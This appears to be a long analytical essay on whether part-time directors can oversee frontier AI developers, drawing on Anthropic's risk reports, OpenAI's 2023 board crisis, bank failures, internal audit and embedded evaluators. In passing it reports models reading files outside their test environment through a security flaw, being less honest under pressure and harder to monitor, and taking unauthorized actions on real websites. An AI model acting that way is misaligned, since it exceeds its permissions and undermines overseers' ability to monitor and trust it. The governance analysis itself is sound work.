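Directors in other industries don't check the technical work themselves. A drug company's board doesn't reanalyze every clinical trial, and Delaware law doesn't require it to. By this reasoning, an AI company's board should settle a few important questions, such as which risks the company will accept and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Management can prepare those decisions carefully and explain the arguments so that a well-informed outsider can follow them.

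The work is also more repetitive than one might expect from ten releases. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so a director who understood them in June could focus on what had changed by September. Anthropic's policy lets one analysis cover several similar models.

Management can also write a frank summary. In the four-page executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that it had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, and that the new model was less honest under pressure than other recent models. It also reports that the model had used a security flaw to read files outside its test environment and might be harder to monitor. A director could read this summary in ten minutes and have plenty to ask about. Management also has a reason to be accurate, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports and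 could object to a misleading one.

Defenders of part-time boards can add that more involvement has a drawback, because directors who help decide how to test each model become part of the team whose decisions they are supposed to judge.

The opposing case begins with the unreliability of summaries. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the system card's executive summary rated the alignment risk "low", but the chapter on alignment risk rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25, sixteen days after the release. The mistake did no harm, since it made the risk seem higher than the company believed. But a busy overseer would be most likely to remember that rating, and the company had published the mistake without noticing.

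Even an accurate summary reflects what management thinks is important, and an outsider might choose differently. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading of the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a case in which unmonitored AI agents without restrictions had access to sensitive resources, and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production training run. A director would want to know whether these were isolated mistakes or signs that the company was working too fast. Finding out takes time with the full report, and probably with the people involved.

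The August report also contains the best evidence that risk can build up between meetings. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests about biology, to exchanges between its models and contractors. There were 133 million such exchanges, and the company downgraded its February verdict on the risk as a result, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A board that meets quarterly would have met three or four times during those months.

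Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a director who studied every page of the February report would have come away with the same wrong impression as one who read only the summary. Finding the gap required checking whether the filters were actually running. A part-time director can ask who does that, but can't do it personally.

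Other problems came to light between Risk Reports. Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents involving its models on July 30 and September 9, and a further group of unintended actions on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government websites, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal effects. Still, the three reports came within 71 days, so a board that meets quarterly could have had no regular meeting between the first and the last.

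The evidence has also become harder for an outsider to judge. A director can compare a test score with a clear threshold. But in the August report, the company had to rely less on such tests for automated research, because models had reached the top of its best ones. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in its February safety policy updates that ruling out one research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In such cases a director has to decide whether to trust an argument, which takes knowledge more than time.

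The argument that directors need to make only a few well-prepared decisions is convincing for matters the company can schedule. It fails for problems that arise unexpectedly or that management has not noticed, and several of these occurred in 2026. The opposing case does less to justify longer hours, because a director who doubled their time would read more of each report but would still learn about an unnoticed gap only when someone inside the company found it.

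### Which tasks fit part-time service

Part-time directors are well placed to set rules in advance. They can approve the safety policy and decide before a training run which results would justify stopping it. They can also reject an argument that relies on competitors being just as dangerous. These decisions need careful thought but seldom have to be made on a particular day. The same is true of choosing directors or outside reviewers, and of reading a Risk Report every few months to check whether the company did what it had planned.

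Part-time directors can keep up with release decisions only if the company gives them enough notice. A committee that gets nearly final evaluation results two or three weeks before a major launch, and can meet by phone when the last results arrive, could make informed decisions about four such releases a year. Reviewing all ten releases this way would be much harder and probably unnecessary, since most of the other models are weaker than one the committee has already examined. The committee would need a rule for exceptions, such as a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

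Part-time directors cannot do work that has to be continuous, such as watching saved copies of a model during training, confirming that filters are running, and sorting through incident reports to find the serious ones. Full-time people have to do this work, regardless of who employs them, but directors can decide what they want to hear about immediately.

Internal use is the hardest case. Researchers may want to use a new model on the day it first performs well, and a director with another full-time job can't promise to be available that day. If the company has to wait 14 days before using the model for research, the director has two weekends to prepare for a call. Without a wait, the board can only set conditions in advance and find out later whether the company followed them.

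## What happened when AI company boards had to act?

Most of what outsiders know about how an AI company's board acts under pressure comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, four of its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the four have since described what they knew and when, in interviews and under oath. Altman rejects much of their account.

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, had six members that autumn. Altman, company president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked there full-time. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center on technology and security. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not agreed on successors.

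### What the directors heard about ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She gave this as an example of how Altman had withheld information from the board for years.

Altman does not seem to deny that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a skeptical forum post, quotes his explanation that the launch was a low-key research release. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and he said he had talked with the board a lot about a plan for future releases. The post also repeats The Atlantic's account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within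 five days.

According to the post, Toner's claim is true but not clearly serious, because nobody has produced a rule that Altman broke. That is a reasonable defense of Altman, but it reflects poorly on the board's arrangements. Without a rule about which launches to report, managers tell the board about the ones they expect to matter, and OpenAI's managers badly misjudged this one. Working extra hours would not have given the directors the information they lacked. A standing instruction to tell the board about every public launch would have taken them almost no time.

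Directors' time, or at least their attention, mattered more with GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI had already finished training. A director could have learned a good deal from a few hours of using it. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, has said that he took his worries about its weak safeguards to a director and found that the director had not tried the model.

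The directors also disagree with Altman about safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review certain uses of new models in advance. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. She has also said that he gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. Altman has replied that he "very significantly" disagrees with her recollection. Nobody has published the documents, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

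Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India. According to Hagey, a director learned of it from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft denied the test when The New York Times asked about it in 2024, then confirmed that it had run small trials that the safety board had not reviewed beforehand but later approved. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the 2026 trial, describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

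A director who spends more time at the company is more likely to have such a hallway conversation, but that is a poor way to learn that a partner has skipped a safety review. The director who had this one had just attended the full meeting and had presumably read the papers for it. Toner's request for documents is more encouraging because it probably took her very little time. If her account is right, the request worked because she compared what the chief executive had said with a record he had not written.

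### The dismissal and the reversal

By the autumn of 2023, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained about how Altman managed people. The outside directors had a different complaint. Several news organizations later reported that, after Toner co-wrote a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI, Altman misled other directors into thinking McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors discovered the discrepancy when they compared their separate conversations with him.

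On November 17, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman quit the same day. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

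The directors had all the legal authority they needed, but they could not keep the company running without the employees and Microsoft. Their problem was mostly a lack of power, which more hours of board work don't fix. Still, they could have improved their chances by sounding out senior staff, lining up a permanent successor, and writing a public explanation that employees would believe.

An outside investigation found much the same weaknesses. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted on a shortened timetable without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to its concerns. It also did not expect its decision to destabilize the company.

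The haste was partly deliberate. Toner has said the directors feared that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. More time for board work would not have removed that fear. But the directors could have hired a law firm to gather evidence quietly, or started keeping written records much earlier, since by Toner's account the trouble had gone on for years.

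Over three months, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for its inquiry. At one minute per document, the reading alone would take 500 hours, more than a director of one of the largest euro-area banks declares for a whole year of board work. No part-time board could carry out an inquiry of this size itself while keeping up with its ordinary work.

### What the review and the trial settled

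WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor and Summers cited these findings in The Economist in 2024 to reject the idea that safety concerns had made replacing Altman necessary. They added that they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of nearly daily contact with the company. Taylor had told reporters in March that the breakdown in trust also involved Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

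Toner's account and the review's finding conflict less than they appear to. She complained that directors couldn't oversee safety processes if they couldn't rely on what they were told about them, not that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product. The review could reasonably classify that as a loss of trust. The summary leaves open whether the directors were right to lose trust, and OpenAI has never published the full report. The board that published the summary had also already decided to keep Altman. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

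Witnesses repeated some of this under oath in the spring of 2026, when a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. In a video deposition, McCauley said that the nonprofit structure had depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

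Murati's testimony is the most relevant to directors' time. She said that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Murati was a full-time employee and one of the company's most senior executives. If she is right, even constant contact with a chief executive does not protect people from being misled, and a director who went from 20 days a year to 60 would have been no better protected. For the same reason, Taylor and Summers's nearly daily contact with Altman is weaker evidence of his candor, though they may simply have had a better relationship with him.

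Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety, also told the court she worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those who left. Musk's lawyer hoped to prove that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the claim was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

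Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Because the suit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, the verdict did little to settle the directors' complaints about Altman's candor.

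### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has since given directors a more formal role in releases. In May 2024 it created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. If these briefings happen as announced, directors should no longer have to learn about a major launch from social media, as they did in 2022.

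Almost nothing is known about how the committee has used its power to halt releases. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

In the best-documented delay, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont attributes the security concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The company does not appear to have explained whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

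This record could mean that researchers raise problems early because they know a committee with the power to stop a release will ask about them. In that case, the committee could be effective without using that power. The record could also mean that the committee approves whatever management has already decided. The timing of the Astra delay doesn't show which explanation is right, because AI executives were due to discuss safety with President Trump the next day, so management had its own reason to look careful. OpenAI could give outsiders some evidence without revealing technical secrets by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed and delayed each year.

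The Astra case suggests that such a committee gets its information from full-time staff, who noticed the behavior and judged it serious enough to report. With more free time, committee members could at most have asked those employees what else they had found.

### Anthropic's trustees and the Mythos rollout

The only reported case of Anthropic's trustees influencing a release is Mythos Preview, which the company offered in April 2026 to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, reported that the trustees had encouraged the limited rollout.

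The trustees had time to do so. Anthropic gave its employees an early version of the model on February 24 and announced the limited release six weeks later, on April 7. If the trustees were already meeting weekly, as later reports describe, they would have met about six times in between.

Outsiders might also plausibly have had some influence on the decision. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model from the public, so management was using its own judgment about public harm. A trustee with a background in national security or public policy could understand that question without reading every evaluation.

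But "encouraged" could mean that the trustees proposed the restriction to reluctant managers, supported one side of an argument inside the company, or told managers that a plan they had already made was good. The trustees would have changed something only in the first two cases. One source isn't enough to establish which of these happened, particularly when readers don't know whether that person attended the meetings or had an interest in making the trust look effective. Some people did have such an interest, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the article appeared.

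Management had its own reasons to limit the release. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and gave this danger as its reason. Fortune (2026) suggested that the model might also have been too expensive to sell widely. Early estimates put its price at about five times that of Opus, Anthropic's previous top model. OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar limited rollout. Anthropic would therefore quite likely have restricted the model without any encouragement.

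The trustees also had less formal power at the time, because their appointees did not become a majority of the board until a week after the announcement. Anthropic describes part of the trustees' job as advising the board and leadership, and their encouragement was closer to advice than to a use of their power to replace directors. The episode is, at most, an example of part-time overseers giving timely advice that management was inclined to accept, and it doesn't show what they could do if management refused.

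An earlier decision about the same model left outsiders much less time. Before giving employees broad access, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model would not damage its own systems. Part-time trustees could hardly have taken part in a review that short. Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that, late in the evaluation, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. If the trustees had formed their view early, they might have relied on evidence that the company later found inadequate.

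### A bank board that met more often

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a useful comparison because its directors met more often as the danger grew. The bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the unrecorded losses on the largest part of the portfolio were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity of about $16 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

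The board's risk committee met often in 2022. It held 18 meetings, or about one every three weeks, compared with seven the year before, according to the bank's filing to stockholders. Those meetings may have been short, and some were probably needed because the bank had no permanent chief risk officer for most of the year.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of the failure in April 2023. It found that the full board had not received adequate information from management about the bank's risks and had not held management accountable for controlling them. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded partly by changing a model to assume that customers would keep their deposits in the bank for longer. This reduced the measured risk without changing the bank's bond holdings. The Federal Reserve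 considered the change poorly supported.

Directors could have caught some of this. The losses on the bonds were in the published accounts, and examiners had told the bank in May 2022 that the board's oversight was ineffective. A director who understood bank balance sheets could have seen the danger in an afternoon, while one who did not might have attended all 18 meetings and been reassured by the revised model's results. This fits the review's criticism that the board lacked information and failed to press management.

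The review did not measure the directors' hours, so it can't show that extra time was useless, but it does make it hard to blame the failure on too few meetings. An AI company's directors would probably find a similar change harder to detect, because a developer can change how it tests a model, or what result counts as dangerous, without breaking any standard comparable to those accountants use to value a bond.

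### Where more hours would have helped

With more time, OpenAI's directors could have tried GPT-4 and talked to the people testing it in 2022. In 2023, they could have documented their case for dismissing the chief executive and planned for the days afterward. Perhaps ten more days a year would have been enough, if the directors had not spent them listening to the chief executive's presentations. Frequent contact at least made it possible for Anthropic's trustees to comment on Mythos before the company announced its decision.

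Working more hours would probably not have alerted the directors to the ChatGPT launch or the test in India, since nobody was required to tell them about either. It also would not have given OpenAI's board a way to keep staff from following Altman to Microsoft. At Silicon Valley Bank, more meetings with the same managers, using the same model of interest-rate risk, could easily have made the directors more confident in a wrong figure.

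## What staff and information would an AI company's board need?

Silicon Valley Bank's directors met often in 2022, but the figures they discussed came from the managers they were overseeing. An AI company's directors will be in much the same position unless someone who understands the technology works for them. Banks and other companies already employ most of the kinds of people who could do this. Their value to the board depends mainly on who can dismiss them and what information they are allowed to see.

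### Analysts who work for the board

Large companies have a corporate secretary, who organizes board meetings, circulates the papers and keeps the minutes. In the United States, the secretary is often the general counsel or a member of the counsel's staff, and so works for the chief executive. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, the whole board appoints and removes the secretary. An AI company could go further and give its board a small secretariat with technical analysts, whom only the board could hire or dismiss.

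Before a major release, the analysts would read the full system card and the results behind it. They would then write the directors a memo of perhaps six pages on what had changed since the last model, which tests the company had dropped, and where its own researchers disagreed. The analysts would have no stake in the launch date, and they could answer a director's question without telling management what the director was worried about.

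The board's analysts need the same access to test results and internal discussions as the company's own risk staff. Delaware law lets a director inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, but a director who has to sue to use that right will get the records too late. A board resolution giving the analysts standing access would be much more practical.

Sir David Walker similarly recommended in his 2009 review of UK banks that boards provide "dedicated support" for non-executives who needed advice beyond what they got through the normal board process. There is little direct evidence that such support improves oversight, probably because few companies have a separate analytical staff for their boards.

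Executives may object that the board's analysts will become a second management team, with researchers answering every question twice and nobody knowing whose view counts. This is a good argument against a large staff, but a few analysts couldn't run an AI company, and the board can let them read documents and ask questions without letting them give instructions.

Directors may also start deferring to the analysts as they once deferred to management. A director who reads only the analysts' memo still depends on a summary. But two summaries by people with different incentives are better than one, because a director can ask why they differ. Analysts could reduce the risk of deference by not recommending how to vote, and directors could do so by sometimes reading the original evidence on one subject.

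### Money for outside advice

In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked nearly 1.9 million of them out of their accounts, some for three weeks. According to Kenadjian, an independent inquiry faulted the board for judging the plan only from internal reports, without asking an outside expert whether it was realistic. Paying for that advice would have allowed the directors to test the plan without having to understand the software themselves.

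Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a company listed in the US can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee considers appropriate. An AI company could give its safety committee the same right. The committee would choose and dismiss the advisers, and their contract would set out what they could see.

Advisers are most useful for answering a defined question, such as whether a biological evaluation was hard enough. They are less useful for noticing that something has gone wrong, because they leave when the job ends. They may also hope for more work from management, so the committee should ask what else their firm sells to the company. It makes more sense to keep a few experts on retainer than to start looking for one when the results arrive, because the company may release the model before anyone signs a contract.

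Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care. This encourages directors to seek advice, but it may tempt them to buy a reassuring opinion and stop asking questions.

### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that checks whether a developer's risk management works. Internal auditors are employees, but their department is organizationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. The committee should also approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of audit, because otherwise the department would have little real independence.

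Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models and are responsible for the risks. The second line would be the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the company's core operations. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and an auditor would then check whether the evaluators ran every test the safety framework requires.

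Auditors might well have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors in less than eleven months. If, for example, people could reach the company's models in 40 ways and auditors checked five of them a month in rotation, they would have checked the contractors' route within eight months, provided it was on their list. Drawing up a complete list would probably have been the hardest part of the job.

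Schuett cites studies linking internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, senior management can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether particular people can recognize a bad practice.

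A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), examines what to audit, how often to audit it, what technical information auditors can access, and whether to use employees or outsiders. If a company releases a model every five weeks, an auditor who follows an annual plan could be checking safeguards for a model that the company has already replaced. It would be better to check a few essential safeguards continuously and review everything else more slowly.

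The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where most of these developers are listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Even where a company has internal auditors, they may spend nearly all their time on financial controls.

### A chief risk officer with access to directors

A chief risk officer is a senior manager who attends the meetings where executives make decisions, and so may hear about a problem before any analyst or auditor does. But the chief executive normally controls the officer's career. The Walker Review recommended that a bank's chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to management, have direct access to the committee's chair, and be dismissed only with the board's agreement. EU law similarly requires the supervisory side of a bank's board to approve the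 removal of the head of risk.

The case of HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, shows why dismissal matters. Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS disputed his account.

The evidence for a chief risk officer who reports to the board is better than the evidence for most kinds of board support. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that large US bank holding companies with stronger and more independent risk management had taken less extreme risk. Cautious banks may give their risk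 officers more power, so the reporting line may explain only part of the difference.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to independent board staff in Anthropic's safety framework. But that officer helps decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, so the board would need someone else to check that decision independently.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In November, he made these embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation. He conceded in the September essay that when Anthropic reports on itself, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit"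 (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Outside testers used to see much less. For a September assessment of Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview. METR could also test the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only a finished model misses risks that arise during internal use and weaknesses in the company's own controls. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about internal use seems right.

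In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The first results are encouraging for a board. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That disagreement would be very useful to a director, who could hardly have discovered it alone.

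METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public but not from directors, who should get the unredacted report and meet with METR without managers present.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had already disclosed the social ties and said that it shared a research center with some employees of AI developers. Anthropic could partly address the objection by allowing only the board or the trust to end an evaluator's access. The social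 ties are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills.

Paying a large firm creates a different conflict. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in an evaluation arrangement (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating. One criterion in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but a large commercial relationship could matter just as much.

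Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners have legal powers, but some still became too deferential. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found in a confidential 2009 report for the New York Federal Reserve that its supervisors were often reluctant to challenge banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk of deference, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

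Evaluators could also leak secrets or let someone steal them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, apparently without reaching sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company equipment should reduce the risk of theft. At least 200 Anthropic employees already receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so sharing them with a few outsiders would only slightly increase the number of people who could leak them.

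Better access also can't make up for gaps in the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is much easier for an evaluator to confirm that a company ran a test than to tell directors what the result means.

### Alerts between meetings

A board can decide in advance which events directors must hear about immediately, as some medical trials do. In 2002, outside experts monitoring a large US trial of hormone therapy recommended stopping part of it early because breast cancer cases had crossed a preset boundary. The experts were not working on the trial full-time, but they received the data regularly and had a rule to compare it with.

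An AI company's board could begin with a short list like this one, which is only an example.

| Event | Who alerts the safety committee | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold in any test, even during training | Head of evaluations | 24 hours |
| Someone may have stolen model weights | Head of security | Immediately |
| A model acts against another organization without permission | Head of security | 24 hours |
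| A required safeguard is off, or nobody has confirmed for a week that it is on | Internal audit | 24 hours |
| Management wants to change a test or threshold after seeing results | Board analysts | Before the change |
| Employees are about to get broad access to a more capable model | Chief risk officer | Before access begins |

These alerts go out whether or not a manager considers the event important. A missing confirmation triggers the fourth, which is meant to catch problems nobody has noticed. The fifth would cover a change like the one Silicon Valley Bank's managers made to their interest-rate model.

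The alerts would give directors the chance to call a meeting, but they should not automatically stop a training run or a release unless the board has separately agreed to that. If each of the six events happened five times a year, the committee would get 30 alerts, and busy directors might start to ignore them. The committee's chair and one analyst could review every alert within a day and call the other members only when necessary, as long as all members could see the full list.

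### What Meta's Oversight Board shows

Meta already pays for a part-time body with a permanent staff, the Oversight Board, which it created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and expected the money to last about six years, at almost $22 million a year. It added $150 million in 2022.

Most members of Meta's Oversight Board have other jobs, such as professor or lawyer. Kate Klonick reported in The New Yorker in 2021 that they worked about 15 hours a week for six-figure pay. Over 48 weeks that comes to 720 hours, or 90 eight-hour days, more than three times what the average euro-area bank director declares. They still depend on several dozen full-time staff to sort the appeals and prepare the cases. In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions.

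A separate company owned by a trust runs the Oversight Board's operations, according to the published trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2019, last amended by the trustees in December 2025). The six individual trustees manage the company, so Meta can't dismiss an analyst over unwelcome work. The agreement also makes protecting the board members' independent judgment part of the trustees' role.

Meta keeps some influence. Trustees need its consent to amend the agreement or the board's charter, and nobody has to add money when the trust runs low, except under a provision on liability. A body that expects to ask for more money in a few years may become cautious as that time approaches.

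The Oversight Board's money and staff also didn't guarantee that it got the information it needed. Facebook told the board that cross-check, its system of extra review for prominent users, affected only a small number of decisions. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system covered at least 5.8 million users, and the board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The board's staff worked outside the company and had to ask for information, and Facebook decided what to tell them. An AI company's board staff would need direct access to the company's records.

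The Oversight Board's trust-held budget would transfer well to an AI company's safety committee, but the Board is also a limited model because its procedure would not. It usually decides within 90 days whether Meta handled a particular post correctly, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A safety committee has to act before a release, sometimes within days, and may not be able to undo a mistake.

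### Three ways to redesign the board

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argue in *Board 3.0* (2019) that part-time outside directors have too little information and support to judge a complicated company. They want some directors to work more like those at companies owned by private equity funds, who can call on the fund's analysts. These directors would sit on a strategy committee, with help from either an analysis office inside the company or a consulting firm. The rest of the board would stay as it is.

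Some evidence supports the private equity comparison. Viral Acharya, Conor Kehoe and Michael Reyner interviewed 20 people in the UK who had served on both public and private equity boards. Fifteen considered the private equity boards more effective, and none preferred the public ones. Directors spent an average of 54 days a year on the private equity boards and 19 on the public ones. The group was small, its members were judging their own work, and they were mostly thinking about creating value for owners.

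For an AI company, the most useful part of *Board 3.0* is its proposal to give directors a staff of analysts. *Board 3.0* also proposes paying these directors largely in long-term stock so that they care about the company's value. That would give the people who know the most about a dangerous model a financial interest in its success. A safety committee could have similar analysts but pay its directors in cash.

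In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose letting stockholders elect a professional firm to serve as the board, much as companies hire an accounting firm to audit their books. The firm could send a biologist to one meeting and a security specialist to the next, and share its research staff among several clients. It would also have a reputation to protect, and more money than an individual director to pay damages if a court found it liable.

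Delaware law doesn't allow a firm to serve as a director, because every director must be a natural person. A bigger problem for AI companies would be finding a suitable firm. Few organizations have the expertise, and the large ones tend to sell other services to the developers or buy AI from them, as Accenture does. If one firm served several developers, they would also worry about their secrets reaching competitors. A company could get many of the benefits by hiring such a firm to assist its directors, who would keep the votes and the responsibility.

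The oldest of the three proposals would require less legal change. In *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991), Gilson and Reinier Kraakman suggested that large investors recruit people to serve on boards as a full-time profession. Each director might sit on about six boards and would depend on the investors, not the chief executive, for reelection. With 225 working days a year, a director on six boards could give each company about 37 days. That is more than the average euro-area bank director declares but less than directors of the largest banks do.

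A director with six board seats would exceed the EU's limit for directors of significant banks, and could face emergencies at several companies at once. An AI company might do better with one or two professional directors who each held at most one other post. They could chair the safety committee and supervise its staff. But a director who gets most of their income from one company has more to lose by opposing it, so someone other than management should decide whether to reappoint them. This would be difficult to arrange at a company controlled by its founder.

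### Can AI read the papers for directors?

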